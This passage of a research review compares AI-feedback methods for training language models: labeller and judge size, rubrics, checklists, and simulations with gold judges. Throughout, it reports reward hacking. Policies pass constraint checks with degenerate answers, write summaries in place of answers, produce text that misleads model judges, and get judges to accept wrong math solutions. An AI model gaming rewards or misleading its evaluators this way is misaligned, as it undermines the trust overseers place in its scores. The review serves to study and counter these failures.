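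However, the three open labellers had already learned from human preferences in the same dataset. Tao and Li fine-tuned each one on the answers people had chosen and then applied DPO to the human choices. Each labeller then picked the answer whose probability DPO had raised by the larger factor. These labellers were in effect small reward models fitted to human labels, while GPT-4 received only a prompt.

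The experiment suggests that size matters little once a labeller has learned the task from people. Cao and colleagues' agreement tests also supported this, since a few hundred labels made up for a judge's smaller size. The experiment does not show how well a 125-million-parameter model would label without such training. But the labeller did not need many human labels. When people had labelled only a sixteenth of the roughly 100,000 pairs, the policy still scored close to one trained on human labels.

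The smallest labeller matched the human choice on only 60.6% of the pairs it labelled. Even so, the policy trained on its labels scored 4.84, against 4.63 for a policy trained on human labels for the same pairs. Over five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.14}{5}} \approx 0.23,$$

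which is larger than the difference of 0.14. The two kinds of label performed about equally well, and the data do not show that the small labeller beat people.

Such inaccurate labels worked partly because most of the errors fell on close pairs. When the labeller agreed with the human, the answer it chose scored 2.27 points higher on average than the one it rejected. When they disagreed, the labeller's choice scored 0.36 points lower on average than the human's, but higher in 44.3% of cases.

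The answers themselves may also have mattered more than the labels. Tao and Li trained one policy only on pairs where the labeller had contradicted the human. It still scored 1.79 points above the untrained model, compared with 2.61 points when they used all the pairs. The preferences can hardly explain this gain, because the preferred answers in those pairs were slightly worse on average. Every policy first learned to imitate the preferred answers, and leaving out that step cut the gain from 2.61 to 1.61. An untrained model probably improves by imitating almost any assistant's answers, whichever labeller picks them, so the labeller's size can make less difference.

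### Who wrote the demonstrations

The gain from a labeller also depends on the answers the policy imitated before receiving feedback. A common recipe in early 2024 was to fine-tune an open model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then train it on preferences from GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-4's feedback was itself useful or whether the gain came simply from GPT-4 being a stronger model than GPT-3.5, which had written the demonstrations.

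The experiments used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset of conversations with GPT-3.5. In the RLAIF runs, the policy imitated demonstrations on 10% of the prompts and learned from preferences on the other 90% with DPO. In the comparison runs, it imitated GPT-4's answers on all the prompts, without preference labels. The policies came from several families of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. On 805 instructions, the evaluator compared their answers with those of an older GPT-3 model.

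When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, preference labels from GPT-4 or Claude could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But imitating GPT-4's answers worked at least as well as RLAIF for every base model. When GPT-4 provided both the demonstrations and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The same was true when Claude provided both.

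Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation that has 100 possible answers. A weak policy usually gives answers near the 40th percentile of quality, and a strong teacher gives answers near the 80th. The labeller's comparisons are perfectly accurate, but they cover only the weak policy's answers. Training on them improves the policy, but it still ends up worse than one that imitates the teacher, because the best answers almost never appear in the comparisons. A more accurate labeller would not help. The comparisons would need to include better answers, or be repeated over several rounds with fresh answers from the policy as it improved.

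The choice of base model mattered too. Sharma and colleagues swapped two models' preference data, so that each trained on pairs containing the other's answers. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs with its own answers and 68.5% after training on pairs with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. Swapping the pairs changed each model's win rate by less than 3 percentage points, while the two models differed by more than 20 points with the same labeller.

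These findings suggest caution about the human-rated results as well. Lee and colleagues' summarisation policies started from a model that had imitated Reddit users' own summaries. Raters liked those summaries much less than the RLAIF ones, so a labeller had a lot of room to improve the policy. A policy that had first imitated PaLM 2 L's summaries might have gained less from that model's labels. Sharma and colleagues do not extend their argument to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

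### The policy as its own labeller

A policy that judges its own answers cannot gain from a stronger labeller's knowledge, so any improvement has to come from its ability to tell its better answers from its worse ones, as in Lee and colleagues' same-size runs. Yuan, Pang and colleagues built a repeated training cycle on this idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). *Self-Judge* (2024) describes the method as follows: a language model scores answers numerically, the scored answers form preference pairs, and the model trains on the pairs with DPO before the next round.

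Fresh answers in every round prevent staleness, but a bias in the model's judgement can carry over from one round to the next. Once the model can no longer distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, further rounds should bring little real improvement, even if the scores keep rising.

A small labeller may judge better if it has something to compare the answers with. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model first answered the question itself. It then used its own answer as a reference to criticise the other answers and choose between them. Policies trained on labels from either the 13-billion or the 70-billion version improved significantly on benchmarks. The method presumably works best on questions that the labeller can answer well.

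Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared a self-judge with a larger judge in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Their prompts combined a request with constraints that a program can check, such as the number of words. The basic reward was the share of constraints that an answer met. Training five policies on this reward alone raised their average success rate on IFBench, a test of such constraints, from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The problem also appears in models that others have trained. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check.

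To protect quality, the researchers gave a 0.1 bonus to answers that met at least one constraint and received an above-average grade from a judge. The judge was either the starting policy or Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows some results for the two policies tested.

| Measure | Tülu 3 8B, self-judge | Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | Qwen3-4B, self-judge | Qwen3-4B, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, constraints met | 28.1% | 26.9% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
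| IFBench, quality out of 10 | 4.64 | 5.43 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| AdvancedIF, pass rate | 30.2% | 28.9% | 44.2% | 46.9% |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 60.3% | 63.3% | 70.0% | 66.1% |

The larger judge gave better results on 6 of 11 measures for Tülu and 8 of 11 for Qwen3-4B. Its clearest advantage was in the quality of Tülu's answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated using the same prompt as the training judge. Tülu's other ten measures were split evenly between the larger judge and Tülu as its own judge.

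The comparison is a limited test of labeller size because the judge controlled only a small bonus. Qwen3-30B-A3B also uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than Tülu's 8 billion. A bonus that needed no judge did better than both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B. That bonus depended on the probability the starting model gave the answer when the request was shown without the constraints. The probability had to fall within a range set by two of the model's own earlier answers, because rewarding high probability without a limit led to long, repetitive text.

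### Rubrics in place of a single overall judgement

In these experiments, the judges had to determine what makes an answer good. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead gave the judge a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For a prompt asking how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the rubric required the correct formula, a dose of about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and an explanation of why a full correction would be risky.

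The researchers turned rubrics into rewards in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1 and important ones 0.7. An answer that meets two essential criteria but misses one important one therefore gets 2/2.7, or about 0.74. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, perhaps because the judge could weigh the criteria differently for each answer.

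The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 16 answers per prompt, and the judge was GPT-4o mini. One baseline was direct RLAIF, in which the same judge graded answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the implicit version scored up to 31% higher than this baseline in relative terms.

An experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts shows how much each kind of information helped the judge.

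| What the judge saw besides the prompt and answer | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by almost 8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4. So part of the apparent benefit of rubrics comes from showing the judge a good answer. The size of the model that wrote the rubric mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, those from a 72-billion version to 32.7%, and those from GPT-4o to 34.2%.

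Gunjal and colleagues also varied the judge while keeping the 7-billion-parameter policy fixed.

| Judge during training | Score with rubrics | Score without rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |

The paper concludes that rubrics help small judges most and make results more consistent across judge sizes. Both conclusions depend heavily on the 22.0% score for the 7-billion-parameter judge without rubrics. Without that judge, scores from plain grades differed by only 0.5 points, while scores with rubrics differed by 2.9 points. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained just 0.1 points from rubrics. In other experiments in the paper, two runs with apparently similar rubrics scored 35.9% and 37.2%, so differences of about a point may be noise. The table does suggest that a 7-billion-parameter judge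 was too weak to grade medical answers without help, and that going beyond 14 billion parameters brought little improvement.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that used an answer key to reward answers to closed questions and a rubric for open ones, which worked better than either reward alone. The survey also notes that a rubric can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

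### Checklists against fitted reward models

Gunjal and colleagues did not include a fitted reward model as a baseline, so their results cannot show whether a developer should use one instead of a judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares the two, though with DPO on stored pairs instead of live scoring. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each of a large set of real user instructions. In the checklist runs, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored both answers from 0 to 100 on every item of a checklist for that instruction. It scored each item 25 times, and the researchers used the average. A small program also checked items such as the number of times a word appears.

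Two baselines used existing reward models, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork and the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM. Two others used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The judge graded four fixed aspects of each answer, such as its truthfulness, for one baseline and gave an overall score for the other. The table shows the results on two tests of instruction following. IFEval checks answers with programs, and its loose score tolerates minor formatting differences.

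| How the researchers chose the preferred answer | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model (8B) | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Judge (72B), four fixed aspects | 71.5 | 69.1 | 80.0 |
| Judge (72B), overall score | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Judge (72B), checklist and programs | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 |

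Training on the judge's overall scores made the policy worse on both tests, while both reward models improved it on InFoBench. Size did not determine the order on InFoBench. Among the methods without checklists, the 8-billion-parameter reward model did best and the 72-billion-parameter judge's overall scores did worst. The same judge was useful with a checklist. The reward models had learned from other data, not from this judge's labels, so the experiment compares existing models and does not isolate the effect of fitting a reward model to a labeller's judgements.

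Some of the checklist's advantage on IFEval may come from the programs, because IFEval checks similar things in a similar way. Checklists are also open to reward hacking. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added to every checklist a requirement that the answer address the request directly, and gave it the highest possible weight.

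### Judges trained on the policy's own answers

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* tests a judge that was trained on the policy's answers, unlike the reward models and the judge in the checklist study. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained it on tasks where they could verify its judgements. It then provided the reward by comparing several of the policy's answers at a time.

This method outperformed RLHF with scalar reward models on mathematics and physics problems and on open-ended instructions. The researchers attribute the result partly to reasoning, since a scalar model scores an answer without working through it and may be easier to exploit. The training data may also have contributed, because scalar reward models usually learn from human preferences, which are a less reliable guide to difficult mathematics than verified answers.

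The trained judge also led to better policies than gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that was only prompted to judge. As in Tao and Li's experiment, training on the task helped more than additional size. A judge trained on other models' answers did worse than one trained on the policy's own. This is evidence that reasoning judges can go stale too, and it suggests that developers should train a judge on answers from the policy it will score.

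### When the evaluator changes

Some of these results hold up under a second kind of evaluation. Tao and Li repeated their comparison of weak-labeller and human labels using two other reward models as evaluators, and reached the same conclusion. GPT-4 also compared policies on 100 prompts, and the policies trained on the weak labeller's choices won about half the time. These checks tested whether the small labeller could replace people. The finding that labellers of different sizes gave similar policies comes from a single policy and has less support.

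Rubrics also outperformed plain grades on a test that the original judge did not grade. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward and graded HealthBench, so it could have favoured a policy trained on its scores. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has an answer key, and there the rubric-trained policy scored up to 7% higher in relative terms. This gain is much smaller than the 31% on HealthBench, but the difference does not measure the judge's bias, because the tests also cover different subjects and skills. The same paper does not check its comparison of judge sizes in this way.

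For mathematics, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* used OpenAI's o3 to decide whether each answer was equivalent to a reference answer. This judgement is less subjective than deciding which of two essays is better. In 168 cases where o3 and a rule-based checker disagreed, o3 was right 94% of the time, according to human labels.

Other results depend on the test. The checklist-trained policy did best on IFEval and InFoBench, but the policy trained with the Skywork reward model beat it by a large margin on AlpacaEval, where a model judges general helpfulness. A developer could justify either training method by choosing the benchmark. In Yoon and colleagues' study, training with the larger judge had a clear advantage only on the quality ratings, where the evaluator answered the same question as the training judge.

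Whether annotators are asked for ratings or rankings can matter as much as which model does the annotating. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both separate ratings and direct rankings of the same answers. The two disagreed on 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators, and the choice between them strongly affected how the trained models performed in evaluation. A policy trained on ratings may therefore look better in a test that uses ratings than in one that uses rankings, even if the evaluator is a different model from the annotator.

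Sharma and colleagues always used the same model, with the same prompt, as both labeller and evaluator. This should have favoured RLAIF, which trains the policy on exactly those preferences, so their main result, that RLAIF failed to beat imitation, is more striking. But GPT-4 may also prefer answers that resemble its own, which would favour the policies that imitated it. Repeating the experiment with Claude left the same problem, because Claude then judged policies that had imitated Claude. Having each model judge the policies trained with the other would have shown how much of the result came from a preference for a familiar style.

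## Simulations in which a stronger model stands in for people

Essays and advice have no agreed measure of quality, so when another model rates a policy's output, it is unclear how much the policy has really improved. Some researchers therefore run simulations in which one large model, the gold judge, takes the place of people, and they treat its verdicts as correct by definition.

The gold judge first labels a fixed set of answers. Researchers train smaller judges on these labels and use those judges to reward a policy. The gold judge also grades the policy's answers during the run, but its grades do not affect training. Researchers can grade dozens of checkpoints and see when the training reward stops tracking the gold score. If the policy is reward hacking, the training reward keeps rising while the gold score falls.

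### The original experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because human labels cost too much for the many measurements they needed. Their gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early RLHF project at OpenAI. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The team fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90,000 of these pairs, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them with PPO. In this design, the gold judge is usually much larger than the models that learn from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that a large gold judge recreates a difficulty with human preferences, which are too complex for a reward model to capture completely.

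The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the reward model's own score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, and found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. The coefficient $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every reward model, but $\beta$ shrank as the reward models grew. If $\alpha$ is 1, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1. A larger reward model thus helped mainly by letting training continue longer before the gold score began to fall.

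Part of the gap between reward and gold score comes from noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. Selecting answers with high scores also selects answers with lucky noise, and the expected gain in gold score is only a fraction of the gain in reward:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances, the gold score rises half as fast as the reward. Noise of this kind never makes the gold score fall, so it cannot explain the fall in the second half of the curve. Gao and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the policy may keep lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping.

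Lee and colleagues call this problem staleness, and the formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from fixing it. If developers split a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and refit the reward model on fresh answers before each stage, the final gold score would rise by $\beta d \log k$, so four stages would add about $1.4\beta d$. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across stages.

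The size of the policy mattered less than the size of the reward model. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved with more.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured more precisely how much additional labels help. The researchers trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold judge, a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama. They did not train a policy. For each test prompt, they generated 8,192 answers, had the small reward model pick the best from samples of increasing size, and recorded the highest gold score its picks reached. This peak score followed $a + b\sqrt{\log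 M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels.

On this curve, going from 600 labels to about 10,300 brings as much improvement as going from 10,300 to 300,000. Doubling the labels from 30,000 to 60,000 brings about a tenth of the total gain from 600 to 300,000. The curve still fitted well after the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but it also implies quickly diminishing returns.

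### Judges trained on the grades of gpt-oss-120b

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues applied the design to the Qwen3 judges described earlier. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The judges without reasoning (answer-only judges) had up to 14 billion parameters, and the reasoning judges had up to 8 billion. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 held-out prompts on a scale from 0 to 9.

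Every policy trained with an answer-only judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually received the top grade from the training judge while their gold scores fell. A larger judge generally raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' results, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues found that the policies had reached these scores partly by learning to write text that misleads model judges, including GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. High gold scores in these runs are therefore poor evidence of good answers. Gao and colleagues had warned that their own results might not hold once policies could manipulate a reward model, which they thought their policies were too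 weak to do.

Reasoning had a different effect with the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters. The gold score peaked higher than with an answer-only judge of the same size, and its later fall was smaller but not eliminated.

The team then varied the judges' training. In one variation, the reasoning judges skipped distillation, the stage in which they imitated the gold judge's reasoning, and developed their own reasoning from that judge's grades. In another, the gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and an answer-only judge used the rubrics both in training and when scoring the policy. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of 738 examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

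| Judge | What it learned from | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | Grades | 87.8 | Ended in reward hacking |
| 14B, answer-only | Grades, with rubrics | 89.7 | Ended in reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | Grades | 85.1 | Ended in reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Grades | 86.0 | Ended in reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | Grades and the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
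| 8B, reasoning | Grades and the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

How often a judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers did not predict how training turned out. The judge with rubrics agreed most often, yet its policies still ended in reward hacking. The 4B judge with distillation and the 8B judge without it had almost the same agreement but opposite results. The difference between them appeared only after the policy had moved away from the kinds of answers used to measure agreement.

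Longer reasoning also helped. The 8B judges trained on low-, medium- and high-effort reasoning scored 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 on agreement with the gold judge. Reward hacking was worse with the low-effort judge than with the medium-effort one, and both led to lower average gold scores than the high-effort judge. Because agreement rose with effort, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of longer reasoning from that of more accurate grades.

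A smaller test with judges that compare two answers gave the same pattern, so the difference between judges with and without reasoning does not depend on grading answers one at a time. The trained 8B judges chose the gold judge's preferred answer 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Llama-3.1-8B again learned to reward hack when trained with the judge without reasoning, and reached high scores from the gold judge when trained with the reasoning judge.

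### Judges of short stories

Raychev and colleagues published a second study of this kind in October 2026 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It gave its verdicts without reasoning, to keep evaluation practical, and picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. It relabelled about 21,800 other pairs, which the team used to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These judges then supplied the preferences for training policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO.

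The gold judge compared stories from different runs and checkpoints, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 200-point lead to about 76%. The table shows the average rating of each run's five highest-rated checkpoints.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | about 1326 |
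| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

Increasing the size of an answer-only judge improved the policy even when the judge was already as large as the policy. With a 4B policy, replacing a 4B judge with an 8B one added 46 points, which corresponds to the new policy winning about 57% of comparisons with the old one. Replacing the 4B judge with a 14B one added 163 points, or a win rate of about 72%. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less steadily, since the 8B judge produced a better policy than the 14B one.

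A regression across all 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type estimates the average effects. With answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size went with an average gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. With reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119. The regression estimates six coefficients from 16 runs, so it describes these runs and should not be used as a forecast.

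#### Accurate judges and weaker policies

Reasoning judges matched the gold judge's labels on fixed pairs more often than answer-only judges at every size. But policies trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and the average difference over all eight was 126 points. The exception was the smallest policy, at 0.6B parameters, which reached 1048 with a 4B reasoning judge and 1013 with an answer-only one. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of the run, by 130 points on average, compared with 60 for the others.

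Raychev and colleagues found the same mismatch within the training of a single judge. They saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages and trained a policy with each version. The version that matched 79.2% of the gold labels led to a better policy than the later one that matched 82.3%.

These differences are uncertain. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the difference in peak rating lies entirely above zero, but the intervals reflect only the recorded comparisons and do not show how much the results might change if the team trained the policies again. Ratings also vary a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. In one run, the rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, a change as large as the average difference between the two types of judge. Averaging the five best checkpoints reduces the effect of this variation, and answer-only judges still do better in seven settings, by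 107 points on average.

A policy could also earn a high gold rating while repeating itself. In one setting with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge had learned from stories by many different people and judged only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across prompts.

To test whether the result depended on the gold judge, Raychev and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best checkpoints. It preferred the story from the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 pairs, or 52.5% (95% interval 42 to 63%). These 42 comprised 17 of the 40 pairs in the setting with 4B judges and 25 of the 40 in the setting with 14B judges. Raychev and colleagues call the check inconclusive.

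The check suggests that the gold judge's preference was unusually strong. The gold judge's peak ratings in these two settings imply that policies trained with answer-only judges should win about 69% and 82% of comparisons, or roughly 60 of the 80. The second judge had more detailed instructions and saw each pair in only one order, which may have added noise. Even so, some of these policies' advantage may reflect the gold judge's particular preferences.

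#### The penalty for drift

None of the three teams found that a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model improved the gold score. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14B answer-only judge, and all four runs ended in reward hacking. In online DPO, Raychev and colleagues got the best results from the weakest of five penalties, with a peak rating of 1122 at $\beta = 0.002$ compared with about 378 at $\beta = 0.1$. Their runs were fairly short, though, and a weak penalty may do more harm in a longer one.

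### Judges that resemble the gold judge

The two recent studies seem to support opposite advice, but in both, the more successful judges reached their verdicts in the same way as the gold judge. In one study, the gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length before it grades, and the highest gold scores came from reasoning judges that had learned to reproduce its reasoning. In the other, Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that gives a verdict at once, and the highest gold scores usually came from answer-only judges.

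The runs without distillation support this reading. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges failed when they had to develop their own reasoning from the grades. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges also had to develop their own, because their gold judge gave only answers and no reasoning to copy. The team did train a 4B judge on reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B model, but that judge matched only 64.7% of the gold labels, compared with 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

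If this interpretation is right, whether reasoning helps a judge may depend on whether it makes the judge work more like the gold judge. A judge that works like the gold judge is more likely to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar answers, so a policy that exploits those mistakes keeps its high gold score. This would also explain how Liu and colleagues' policies could mislead both the judge that trained them and the gold judge.

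Raychev and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from when answers are unlike their training data. Their gold judge and answer-only judges all started as Qwen3 models and give verdicts in the same way, so they may revert to similar preferences. The team has not tested this by comparing the gold judge with the original 32B model on early and late stories.

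The studies also differ in other ways that could explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues trained policies on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO without a penalty, while Raychev and colleagues used about 460 steps of online DPO on stories. The second team may have stopped before its answer-only judges failed. A single experiment that paired each type of judge with each type of gold judge would help separate these explanations. It would not show which type of gold judge better stands in for people, whose judgements may resemble neither.

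The evidence that size helps is stronger, because larger judges without reasoning gave higher peaks in all three sets of experiments. Gao and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues took the gold judge and the smaller judges from one model family, so a larger judge may have done better partly because it was more like the gold judge. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing an OpenAI gold judge with Qwen3 judges, and larger judges without reasoning still helped.

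### Judges without further training

Direct RLAIF normally uses an off-the-shelf labeller, so the runs with untrained judges match it most closely. In Liu and colleagues' study, an untrained Qwen3-4B reasoning judge soon gave the policies higher grades, but the policies' gold scores improved only a little. Raychev and colleagues compared trained and untrained 4B judges with a 4B policy. The ratings below come from a separate set of comparisons and cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

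| 4B judge | Peak with untrained judge | Peak with trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 476 | 961 |
| Reasoning | 542 | 803 |

Training the judge raised the peak for both types of judge, and by more for the answer-only one. The trained reasoning judge lost its advantage late in the run. At step 450, its policy led the untrained judge's policy by 577 to 414, but at step 460 it trailed by 501 to 542.

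The design favours trained judges because they learn from the labels of the same gold judge that later grades the policies. An untrained judge may have sensible standards that differ from the gold judge's. In Liu and colleagues' tests, training raised an answer-only Qwen3-14B's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 87.8. These results show the value of labels from whoever will assess the policy, but they don't show that off-the-shelf judges are of little use when people are the final judges. In Lee and colleagues' human-rated runs, direct scoring by an off-the-shelf PaLM 2 XS clearly improved the policy.

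### Mathematics with known answers

In mathematics, an answer key can take the place of the gold judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The judges were eight untrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution was right. The reward depended on how much more likely the judge was to reply "Yes" than "No". This is a form of direct RLAIF in which the experimenter knows the correct answers.

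Wang measured how far training had fooled each judge. Before training, he set a threshold for each judge at which it accepted 80% of correct answers. If the judge accepted a share $f_0$ of wrong answers at that point and a share $f$ later, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}.$$

This measure is 0 if the judge is no easier to fool than at the start, and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. The table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33% of the held-out problems before training.

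| Judge | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 with how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, though the 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14. Size alone predicted the fooled fraction poorly across families, since the fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

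Even the best judges did little to improve the policies. No combination raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any checkpoint, and with 200 test problems a gain of that size could be chance. Stronger judges helped mainly by preventing the large losses that weak judges caused.

Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it could learn from a correct reward. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve may have had little to do with the judges.

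When the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge of the same size and family, the fooled fraction reached 0.97 and accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. But same-size labelling had improved the policy in Lee and colleagues' runs on summaries. A small model can probably recognise a poor summary at a glance more easily than an arithmetic error, and Wang's judges had to answer without working through the problem.

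A judge's own ability seemed to matter more than its lead over the policy. Wang compared a 3B judge paired with the 0.5B policy and a 7B judge paired with the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge had the larger lead, since it was about six times the size of its policy and the 7B judge was about five times the size of its own. But the 3B judge's fooled fraction passed one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

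The study has two to four runs per combination and covers only small models on one task. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang states that he checked the figures and numbers.

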